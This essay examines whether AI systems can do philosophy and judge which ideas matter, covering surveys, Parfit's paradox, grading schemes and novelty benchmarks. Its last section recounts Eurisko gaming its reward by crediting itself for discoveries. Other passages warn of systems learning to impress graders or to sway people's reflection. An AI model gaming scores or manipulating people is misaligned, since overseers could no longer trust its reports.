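Philosophers can seldom test an answer directly, which is why they need to ask how well an AI system reasons about other things. This is true even when an experiment looks as though it should settle the question. In Newcomb's problem, a player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Some philosophers would take only the opaque box, because players who do so nearly always leave with $1 million. Others would take both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

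Playing Newcomb's problem as a real game and counting the winnings wouldn't settle whether to take one box or both. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 blog post, one reader was surprised that anyone could admit one-boxers end up richer and still argue for taking both boxes. Another replied that the problem's description more or less states that one-boxers end up richer, so two-boxers already knew it. The two camps disagree about what makes a choice rational, and the winnings are evidence only for people who already think rational choosers end up richer.

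### How far philosophers disagree

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey about their views, and 1,785 completed it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the share who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%, take one 31%, other 30% |
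| Which theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26%, other 12% |
| Is there an external world that people can know about? | Yes 80%, other answers about 20% |

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at least 63% of the respondents did not endorse the correct one, so an editor who asked a randomly chosen philosopher which theory was right would probably get a wrong answer.

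Specialists in normative ethics were just as divided over the ethics of eating meat as philosophers in general. About 49% of the specialists thought it was ordinarily wrong to eat meat, compared with about 45% of all respondents. Philosophers also disagree about method. Half of the respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods, and 29% rejected it.

The survey probably makes philosophy look more divided than it is, because nobody polls people on questions they consider closed. About 88% of respondents thought philosophy had made at least a little progress. But Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer the majority views in their survey as a guide to the truth.

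Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares ethics with long-range forecasting. Nobody can check today what an AI system predicts about 2050, but people can grade its forecasts for next month to see whether its methods work. Ethical questions have no short-term version that people could check in the same way. Historians can find out how moral opinion changed, but they can't tell from that whether it improved.

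### What a reader can still check

A reader who can't check a conclusion can still find faults in the argument for it. The easiest thing to check is validity, whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Consistency is almost as easy. Suppose an AI system writes that people may eat pigs because pigs can't reason about right and wrong, and in another answer writes that babies have a full right to life. Babies can't reason about right and wrong either, so the system must revise one of these answers or identify another difference that justifies treating pigs and babies differently. A program could search thousands of the system's answers for such conflicts.

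Readers can also test a principle against judgements they feel sure of. Many philosophers once thought that knowledge was justified true belief. But if somebody looks at a stopped clock that shows three o'clock, and by luck it is three o'clock, their belief is true and most people would call it justified, yet few would say they know the time. Philosophers usually respond by changing the definition, but they could instead keep it and decide that the person does know the time. People who adjust principles and judgements until they fit together are seeking what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith says that philosophers give intuitions considerable but not unlimited weight, and also care whether a principle is simple and appealing in its own right. Two careful people may therefore reach different conclusions.

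Readers can judge how an author treats objections without sharing the author's view, although this is harder to score. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* prints judges' comments from a competition on using AI to automate philosophy, which received 90 essays. Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 for arguing that wisdom consists largely of habits and know-how built up from experience. One judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, was persuaded that this explained much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. Another, David Manley, thought wisdom depended more on reasoning openly about when to trust such habits. A third, Linh Chi Nguyen, praised the essay because whenever an objection came to mind, Laine addressed it within a few paragraphs, sometimes only by admitting that he had no answer.

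The judges disagreed about Laine's thesis but could still see that he had argued for it well. They did not reward only rigour, however. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for a more ambitious essay, although Nguyen complained that it asserted many claims without arguing for them and Saad wished Ruthenis had been more cautious. Saad also recognised many of the ideas from blogs, and thought he would otherwise have greatly overestimated the essay's originality.

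These checks are much more useful for finding bad arguments than for choosing between good ones. A consequentialist and a deontologist can both argue validly, avoid contradicting themselves and answer every objection, even though at most one of them can be right.

### A proof in moral philosophy

One proposal is to have AI systems write proofs in moral philosophy, where at least part of the work has a definite check. The most useful candidates are impossibility theorems, which show that several attractive principles can't all be true. A well-known one is based on work that Derek Parfit published in the 1980s on comparing populations. It has four premises:

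1. If everybody in a population becomes happier, and extra people with lives worth living also come into existence, the result is better.
2. If two populations are the same size, and one has more total happiness and shares it equally while the other shares it unequally, the first is better.
3. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
4. A very large population of barely happy people is never better than a small, very happy one.

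Now consider three populations, with happiness measured so that any life above zero is worth living.

| Population | People | Happiness of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 101 | 1,101,000 in all |
| | and 1,000,000 more | 1 | |
| C | 1,001,000 | 2 | 2,002,000 |

Premise 1 implies that B is better than A, because the original thousand people are happier and the million extra people have lives worth living. Premise 2 implies that C is better than B, because C has the same number of people and almost twice the total happiness, shared equally. Premise 3 then implies that C is better than A. But premise 4 implies that C is not better than A, because C is a very large population of barely happy people and A is a small, very happy one. The last two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false.

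Anybody can check this proof by hand, and a proof assistant could check it too, but neither check would show which premise is false. Michael Huemer accepts the first three and concludes that C is better than A. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not always carry over in the way premise 3 requires. Others reject premise 1 because they don't think that adding happy people makes the world better. The proof can't settle this disagreement, because it uses "better" only as a label for some relation between populations, and every step would still be valid if a made-up word replaced it throughout.

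Checking the proof also can't show that the theorem is interesting. The faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture discussed earlier was worthless because its hypotheses contradicted one another. An impossibility theorem also shows that its premises contradict one another, but this is a discovery only if people had good reason to believe every premise. An AI system could produce thousands of contradictory lists of premises that nobody had found plausible. It could also prove a known result again in different words. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's right to decide some private matters. A proof that no AI adviser can always do both would pass every formal check but add almost nothing to Sen's result.

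Even so, this is useful work for a machine. A person who could comfortably believe all four premises before the proof now has to choose which one to give up. But they would need some reason to trust an AI system's judgement before relying on its opinion about that choice.

### Philosophers grade the machines

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. In one plan he describes, human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason. Developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after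 it.

Graders on every rung are supposed to reward skill rather than agreement. A grader who thinks consequentialism is false should still give high marks to a consequentialist who makes careful distinctions and finds the hardest objections, much as Manley could have done with Laine. The plan assumes that both people and AI systems can recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is far easier to see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to write like him. If that holds on every rung, the ladder could reach far above an ordinary starting point. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate one another as well as the plan requires.

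Even perfect graders might not lead anyone to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian may be just as good at philosophy as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would produce brilliant advocates of both views. He replies that anybody who gets good enough at biology can see that evolution is true, and that enough skill in philosophy may likewise let people see which view is right. However, biologists had evidence from fossils, breeding experiments and eventually DNA, and the survey suggests that a doctorate in philosophy doesn't let people see the truth about ethics in the same way.

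Bentham's Bulldog gives better examples, such as logical positivism, which he says philosophers now know is false, though serious thinkers once believed it. Positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Critics noticed that this claim meets neither condition, so it seems to fail its own test. They did not need an experiment to see this, but a claim that undermines itself has the kind of formal fault that graders can find.

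His other example is average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average happiness. If everyone alive is in agony, at −100, adding a million people at −90 raises the average, so the theory implies that adding them is an improvement. Most philosophers find this absurd and reject the theory, though it contains no contradiction. They do seem to agree on something substantial here, but only because they share a reaction to the case. The ladder can pass that reaction on only if graders mark down systems that lack it.

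The graders then can't be neutral. Bentham's Bulldog allows them to count a sufficiently wrong answer, such as the conclusion that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning. But a philosopher who finds it absurd to prefer population C to population A may treat Huemer's conclusion the same way. Huemer would give it full marks, so later generations of the system would learn to satisfy whichever philosopher graded first.

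The choice of initial graders matters even more when they could come from different traditions. In the comments on Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), a reader imagines a model trained to write like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Many English-speaking philosophers would call it bad at philosophy, and philosophers closer to Derrida would say the same of a model trained to write like their English-speaking colleagues. Each group could start its own ladder and see steady progress on it.

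### Trusting the system with the best record

Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, has suggested a way to choose an AI reasoner that doesn't depend on philosophers' grades. As Bentham's Bulldog explains it, developers would train several very capable systems to follow different rules of reasoning. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another might apply simple general principles even when they have strange consequences. The developers would compare the systems on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting whose answers can be checked, then put the uncheckable questions to the system that did best.

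People already reason this way about one another. A doctor whose diagnoses usually turn out to be right deserves some trust on a case that nobody will confirm. The plan could also expose habits that spoil moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog mentions that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save birds from oil ponds. The average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A system that neglected scale in this way would also make bad forecasts, so Shulman's tests would probably catch it.

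Skill at forecasting may not transfer to moral questions, because the two may not be much alike. Archaeologists could trust AlphaPot, the imagined pottery program, because the broken pots were much like the ones they had tested it on. Suppose the system that prefers simple principles does best on the tests, and then reports that population C is better than population A. Its preference helped in physics because nature turned out to follow fairly simple laws. The test results don't show whether morality does too, which is another philosophical question.

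More than one system may also come out best on checkable questions. Two systems could be identical except that one gives no weight to the suffering of animals. They would prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, including how animals behave and what people think about them. No set of checkable questions could separate them, but they would give opposite answers about factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that training for accuracy in other areas will tend to produce them, and says that if this plan can't provide assurance, it is hard to see what could.

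A harder test would use questions that were once philosophical and later became checkable, such as whether matter consists of atoms. Developers could train systems only on texts written before the answer was known and see which rules of reasoning led to it. These questions are closer to philosophy than forecasting next month's election is. But the questions scientists have answered are probably not typical of those that remain, and few were about right and wrong.

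### What people would accept on reflection

Both plans assume that there is a truth for the reasoner to find. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants a standard that would still apply if there isn't one. He asks whether a system is good at "human-like philosophy", the sort that humans would endorse after careful, informed reflection. What people would endorse then may differ from what they accept now. For example, someone who eats meat today might conclude after such reflection that eating meat is wrong.

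Carlsmith ties the standard to humans because people often have to apply a familiar concept to a case it wasn't made for. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case, but people could still care a great deal that an AI system extends it their way, just because it is theirs. Carlsmith thinks that all rational beings might converge on similar mathematics and science, but that ethics may depend on human psychology. If so, teaching an AI system ethics would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them algebra.

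To apply the standard, developers would collect examples of people reasoning well when they meet new cases and train systems on them. The best human judges would evaluate the results, then use AI help to evaluate reasoning they couldn't follow unaided. Developers would also let systems reflect on their own principles in a contained setting to see what conclusions they reach, and try to inspect the reasoning process as well as the answer. Carlsmith expects very capable systems to learn what humans would endorse. He is more worried that they won't be disposed to reason that way when it matters.

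This standard makes some questions partly checkable. An AI system can predict what a person would think after a month of reading and discussion, and researchers could test the prediction by giving volunteers that month and then asking what they think. They couldn't do the same for a century of reflection, or for a question too complicated for any human to follow.

But people may not all reach the same conclusions on reflection. Huemer and Temkin have both thought about population ethics for far longer than a month, and they reject different premises. Carlsmith concedes that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even on reflection, and treats whose philosophy to use as a separate question that people have to answer, like whose instructions an AI system should follow. That division is fair, but an editor who wants to know whether an argument is good would get a separate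 verdict for each kind of reader.

AI systems could also influence the reflection they are supposed to predict. Carlsmith imagines a system that correctly predicts that people will give opposite answers depending on how it explains a question. Asking them won't show what they really think, because the system has to choose an explanation first. If the question is whether a certain way of talking to people is manipulative, any choice of explanation may already assume an answer.

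People who believe in objective moral truth also object that careful reflection could still end in error. On the podcast, Adelstein leaned toward asking AI systems to do what is objectively good instead of what humans would want on reflection, though he expected the two to coincide eventually. The choice matters mainly if they don't. A system that follows Carlsmith's standard would then be reporting what humans are like, and people who wanted to know what is right might mistake its answer for moral truth.

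### When several systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of these methods and trusting the answers they agree on. Agreement between different reasoners can be strong evidence. If three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they are right about 93% of the time when all three agree.

If the systems all learned the answer from the same books, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one system's opinion, and the figure stays at 70%. The leading models come from different companies, but they train on much of the same human writing. Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog relies on this overlap with human writing when he expects AI systems to pick up human intuitions from their training data, so that even a system with no feelings could agree that pointless pain is bad. That answers the worry that a machine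 might lack our moral sense, but it also means that agreement among ten models that pointless pain is bad largely reflects one source.

Developers could test how much of the agreement comes from shared sources by removing every text that defends a particular moral view from one system's training data and checking whether the system still arrives at that view. If it did, the agreement would be better evidence for the view. The experiment would be expensive, and the removal would be somewhat incomplete because an opinion can influence a lot of writing that never states it. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If systems trained on nearly the same books still give different answers, at least some of them are wrong or the question has no single answer.

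### Whether anyone knows what good philosophy is

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currencies, thinks that plans like these start in the wrong place. He wants people to study metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophers are doing and why it ever works. In his 2024 post, Dai compared AI philosophy with the trouble image generators then had with hands, which they often drew with six fingers or two thumbs. He expected developers to fix this eventually, because anybody can see that a hand is wrong, people understand how hands work, and it is easy to take more photographs of them. Image generators have since improved greatly. In philosophy, though, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody can state the principles that make them good, and it is hard to tell whether a system is getting better.

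In a comment below the post, Dai explained why apparent progress could be worse than none. Almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy at that time, because they were obviously bad at it. If they came to seem much better than they were, many people would start to trust them and could be hard to dissuade. A ladder of graders could easily have this effect, because scores would rise whether the systems were learning to reason or only to impress. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems would inevitably fall behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

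Other people think Dai exaggerates how unusual philosophy is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks philosophers, like other researchers, mostly make small contributions that build on earlier ones. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if the methods overlap, a system that can do the work of scientists and mathematicians should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies could work on small problems at once. Shulman's plan would also look much safer, because skill would have to transfer only between more similar fields. The post still concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

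One reply to the post explains why. Mathematicians have set theory and formal logic, which define fairly precisely what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule that predicts data by considering every computer program that could have produced them and giving shorter programs more weight. Both are imperfect, but nobody has anything similar for philosophy. Another reader adds that scientists can usually settle their definitions and move on, while philosophers have to keep asking whether the definitions were right.

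This shows that philosophy is less well understood, but people may still be able to recognise good work in it. Euclid's readers could tell a good proof from a bad one more than two thousand years before anybody formalised logic, and Newton's readers could judge his physics without Solomonoff induction. But they also had practical checks that moral philosophers lack. A surveyor who relied on a false theorem would get the wrong area for a field, and an astronomer could look for a planet where Newton's theory placed it.

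*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay by Ruthenis, is one attempt to supply the missing account. Ruthenis proposes that philosophical reasoning is the search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. Good concepts should work on new examples without special adjustments. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but wood gets lighter when it burns and some metals get heavier, so phlogiston had to have positive weight in one case and negative weight in the other. On Ruthenis's account, people could tell from this adjustment that the concept was a bad one.

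His test could help judge an AI system that proposed new concepts for psychology or economics, fields that grew out of philosophy. It is less useful for ethics, because a theory that ignores the pain of pigs may predict pigs' behavior as well as one that counts it. Manley, who judged the essay, thought it described one characteristic activity of philosophers rather than philosophy as a whole.

Some doubt that there is anything for such an account to describe. In the comments on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, one reader suspects there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. The reader also argues that people get confused when they reason abstractly for too long without testing themselves against the world, and expects to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking hard. Dai asked which philosophical questions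 this would clear up. Running a company might well teach people how others behave and how often their own plans fail, but it is hard to see how they could learn from it whether population C is better than population A.

People can test for the danger Dai describes without first settling what philosophy is. They could ask an AI system to write the best essay it can for premise 1 and the best it can against it, then give each essay to different graders who don't know the other essay exists. If both essays get top marks, the marks measure how well the system can argue for any position it is given. The essays might still be worth reading, but neither the marks nor the system's skill would be a reason to believe either conclusion.

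## Whether importance can be turned into a measure

Human graders are slow, and one AI system can produce hundreds of ideas in a day. If a program could score ideas for importance, editors could use it to sort manuscripts, and AI systems could use it to choose which of their own ideas to pursue. Researchers have been trying to write such a program since the 1970s.

### Rules of interestingness

Douglas Lenat built AM, the first well-known program to invent mathematical concepts, for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. AM started from about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists. It could have combined these forever, so Lenat gave it about 250 rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. These rules gave a property that only some objects have higher priority than one that all objects have. They also led AM to examine extreme cases.

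Once AM had multiplication, it defined the divisors of a number and examined numbers with very few of them. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every number factorises into primes in only one way, and rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture.

After that, most of AM's output was dull. Lenat thought that rules suited to sets were too general for numbers, and that AM needed a way to write new ones. He and John Seely Brown later argued that AM had also benefited from its programming language, Lisp, in which a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. If so, AM's rules deserve less credit than they first seemed to.

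In *On the Notion of Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000), Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh compared AM with four later programs. The programs relied on similar criteria: whether the known examples support a conjecture, whether it is new, how surprising and complicated it is, how many objects it applies to, and whether it helps with a task the user has set. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, for example, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept a new inequality only if every stored graph satisfied it and, for at least one of them, it gave a tighter bound than all earlier inequalities. Graph theorists, including Erdős, worked on its conjectures.

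Colton's program, HR, produced the concept of integers that are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 12 has 6 divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton published the idea as new and later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990.

An idea can satisfy all these criteria and still not matter. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy gave an example: 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). This is true, surprising and easy to state, but Hardy thought it had no mathematical importance because it leads to no further mathematics. A programmer could add a rule against facts that depend on writing numbers in base ten, but would need more rules for other kinds of curiosity.

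George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise the rules, and kept the versions that helped a program rediscover more of elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields. These rules did better than hand-written ones. But the researchers chose them for finding concepts that mathematicians already value, so the rules may miss valuable concepts of an unfamiliar kind.

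### Citations and delayed recognition

Citation counts are the most common alternative, because they record what other researchers did with an idea. Raw counts favour older papers, so researchers usually adjust them. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) divides a paper's citations by its age in years and sorts the results into five levels. The lowest level covers papers with at most about 0.3 citations a year, and the highest starts at 40 a year.

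Citations track some kinds of use much better than others. Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein in a solution is one of the most cited in history. Biochemists cited it whenever they used the method, but Lowry did not consider it a great paper. People stop citing results that become part of everyone's education. An engineer who uses calculus, for example, does not cite Newton. Tao's highest goal for a mathematical result is a place in the definitive theory of its field, and a result that gets there may stop being cited.

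Recognition can also come very late. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a paper about the connection between distant particles that physicists now call entanglement. Most of its citations came after the early 1990s, when physicists began to use entanglement in computing and cryptography. Qing Ke and colleagues (2015) looked for such delays in 22 million papers and found no sharp line between papers with delayed recognition, known as "sleeping beauties", and ordinary ones, so removing a few odd cases would not solve the problem.

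A paper published in 2012 might go uncited for ten years and then collect 60 citations a year for four years. On Kale and colleagues' scale, it would be at the lowest level in 2022. By 2026 it would average about 17 citations a year and be at the second-highest level, although the paper itself had not changed. Waiting longer gives a better verdict, but an editor or an AI system has to choose now.

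### Combining several scores

A rubric combines a judge's separate scores for several qualities. The scientists Polanyi described balanced plausibility, value and originality without a formula, but a program needs one. Suppose a judge gives each of three ideas a score out of 10 for originality and another for usefulness.

| Idea | Originality | Usefulness | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Scores multiplied |
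|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2 | **6.9** | 4.1 | 18 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **36** |
| Third | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | **7.2** | 27 |

Each rule gives a different winner, although nobody disputes the scores. With a weighted average, the second idea wins only if the weight on originality is between 0.50 and 0.57. Multiplying favours the second idea because one low score pulls the whole product down. Multiplying suits an editor who has no use for an original idea that nobody can apply. A funder who will accept many failures for one breakthrough may prefer the first idea.

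The weights people state may not be the ones that decide the result. Suppose a judge gives three ideas 9, 6 and 3 for originality and 2, 6 and 9 for usefulness. With equal weights, the first idea comes last with an average of 5.5, and the other two tie at 6. If the judge avoids extreme scores for usefulness and gives 5, 6 and 7 instead, the order for usefulness stays the same, but the averages become 7, 6 and 5, so the first idea wins. Originality now counts for more because its scores are more spread out than those for usefulness.

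The same problem arises with real systems. In *GROUND, ITERATE, TRACE*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate research ideas from several programs. When all the programs ran on GPT-5.4, the AI Scientist, the forerunner of Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, averaged 4.69 for originality and 7.90 for feasibility. The Research Ideation Agent, whose instructions ask for unconventional ideas, averaged 7.16 for originality and 4.37 for feasibility. The researchers did not combine the two scores. A weight of 0.7 on originality would have put the Research Ideation Agent first, while a weight of 0.7 on feasibility would have put the AI Scientist first.

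Some developers choose such weights by hand. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program called ClaimNov that divides a proposal into claims and scores how new each one is. It then combines the scores, giving a claim about the problem a weight of 0.4, a result 0.3, a method 0.2 and a resource such as a dataset 0.1. A proposal with only two claims, a new problem and an old dataset, would score 0.8 out of 1, while an old problem and a new dataset would score 0.2. Liu and colleagues say the weights reflect assumptions about AI research and would need adjusting for other fields.

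No experiment can find the correct weights for a measure of importance, because they depend on what somebody wants from research. Publishing the weights at least lets people see whether they disagree about the ideas or about what research is for.

### AI judges of novelty

Many AI research systems ask a language model whether an idea is new and discard it if the answer is no. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on the wording of the request in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They paired highly rated ICLR conference papers, whose originality reviewers had praised and never disputed, with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each generated in a single attempt. They then asked six models, including Sonnet 4.5, which idea in each pair was more novel. A computer science professor who judged 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every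 time.

In one version of the request, the researchers told GPT-5.4 that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not. When they removed this sentence and asked only which idea was novel, the model changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below chance. We can see that this is a serious fault without knowing the right answers, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be correct.

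GPT-5.4 was a less steady judge than Claude Opus 4.6 on pairs that included AI-generated ideas, but testing them on human papers would not have exposed the problem. When both ideas in a pair came from people, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21, so a developer would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was the steadier judge.

Giving the judges more time to reason or showing them related papers helped little. One judge correctly called an idea novel, then dismissed it as a combination of existing ingredients after seeing one paper on each of the two concepts it combined. Changing the wording can also change which AI system seems more creative. In comparisons between stronger and weaker idea generators, this reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

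*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested whether models could grade the novelty of ideas, rather than choose between two ideas. Its benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from earlier ICLR submissions, each with a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on reviewers' scores that largely agreed. Seven models scored a test set of 277 ideas, using summaries of related work. Their reasons closely resembled the reviewers', but their scores did not match. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that had a benchmark score of 1. GPT-5, from August 2025, did best, with 17.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to each of the five scores.

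The best models' scores were wrong by 0.93 points on average. A program that answered 3 every time would be wrong by only 0.86, because most of the ideas deserved a score near the middle. An average error of about one point is therefore less reassuring than Schopf and Färber suggest, and a well-argued explanation from one of these models is weak evidence that its score is right.

Liu and colleagues examined the novelty checks in existing AI research systems. They rewrote each of 95 recent papers in four ways to look like a new proposal. The checks could consult the original papers, so a good check should reject all 380 proposals. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should accept, because the ideas matched no earlier work but at least partly matched papers that researchers later published.

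| Check | Disguised papers rejected, out of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |

Some of the checks reject nearly everything and others almost nothing. For three of them (ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI Scientist-v2), the researchers had to set the pass mark or add a final verdict, so their results partly reflect those choices. ClaimNov is the researchers' own program, and its results do not differ significantly from CoI-Agent's. The same language model wrote the disguises, generated the ideas and served as the judge in most of the checks, which may have affected the results. Even so, a system with one of the stricter checks would probably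 reject many ideas that researchers would later think worth publishing.

Yu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Their novelty judge retrieves related papers, and then three models rate how much of a proposal's method those papers already contain. On 98 proposals that experts had scored in an earlier study, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the experts', where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the judge and the experts would put about 63 of every 100 pairs of proposals in the same order, compared with 50 for guessing.

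That is close to the agreement that Yu and colleagues estimate between two panels of experts, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.30 below the panels' figure to 0.25 above it. The judge could therefore be much worse than a second panel or clearly better. The researchers also used these 98 proposals to design the judge, which probably made it look better than it would on new ones.

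### Why novelty is easier to test than importance

Most of the evidence about whether an idea is new already exists, and one earlier paper with the same idea is enough to show that it isn't. Liu and colleagues could therefore test novelty checks on disguised papers, with the originals either available or removed. The check from Si and colleagues rejected all 380 disguised papers when the originals were available and 359 when they were not, so it can hardly have been responding to the originals.

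Nobody can run the same test for importance, because no existing document makes an idea important. Researchers therefore have nothing to add or remove. An idea's importance depends on what people will do with it, which depends on what else they discover. Importance also depends on their purposes, at least on Kitcher's account. Two people with the same complete library could agree about whether an idea is new and still disagree about whether it matters.

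Novelty is also a poor substitute for importance. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which AI systems proposed and ran methods for seven machine-learning competitions. The correlation between how novel the methods seemed and how well they worked was −0.06, or practically zero. The novelty ratings may have been accurate, since a new method can easily be worse than an old one.

### Training models to predict what a field will value

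Since 2025 several groups have trained models on records of which papers researchers later valued. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. During training, a model read the titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about the pair, and received a reward when it chose the more cited paper.

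A model's answer counted as correct only if it made the right choice with the papers in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic or covered very similar topics, so the model had learned more than which researchers and subjects are popular.

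The citation-trained model may still have learned a subtler kind of fashion. The training pairs leave out close cases, and citations to a 2025 paper can only show what people noticed within a year or so. The model also predicted with 86.3% accuracy which papers would get more attention online. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that it learned something general about scientific value, but we would expect the same result if it had learned what attracts attention.

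*MIRAI* (2026) describes a model that predicts how many citations a paper will receive. For papers from 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations after five years, which amounts to putting about 72 of every 100 pairs of papers in the right order. It did worse on more recent papers, partly because they differed more from the papers it was trained on. Such a model needs retraining as a field changes, but the newest training papers always have the least complete citation records.

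Tong's group and Kale's also used their predictors to train systems that generate ideas. Tong and colleagues gave a generator a published paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. The predictor compared every pair, and the generator received more reward for ideas that won more comparisons. Three other language models chose the trained generator's idea over the original generator's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a predictor that had never been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on citation data.

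Kale and colleagues trained a predictor on the five citation levels described above. It chose the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. They then trained a generator to produce ideas that the predictor would score highly, and asked three OpenAI models whether each generated idea was impactful compared with a published idea on the same problem.

| Evaluator | Original generator | Trained generator |
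|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 19.9% |

All three evaluators preferred the trained generator, which is some evidence of a real difference. But GPT-4.1 approved the original generator's ideas more often than GPT-5.1 approved the trained generator's, so the percentages depend more on the evaluator than on the training. Neither group carried out any of the ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) says this area still lacks clear signals for training or evaluating such judgement, and avoids scoring models as having good or bad taste.

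### How training spoils a proxy

A score that is a good guide to ideas whose authors ignored it can mislead when authors write to raise it. For example, papers in complex prose were more likely than others to be published until authors could get such prose from a language model, after which they were less likely to be.

Lenat met the same problem in the early 1980s with Eurisko, the successor to AM. Eurisko could write its own rules, and it raised a rule's value whenever that rule helped create something good. One of the new rules quickly reached almost the highest possible value. When Lenat investigated, he found that it only looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators.

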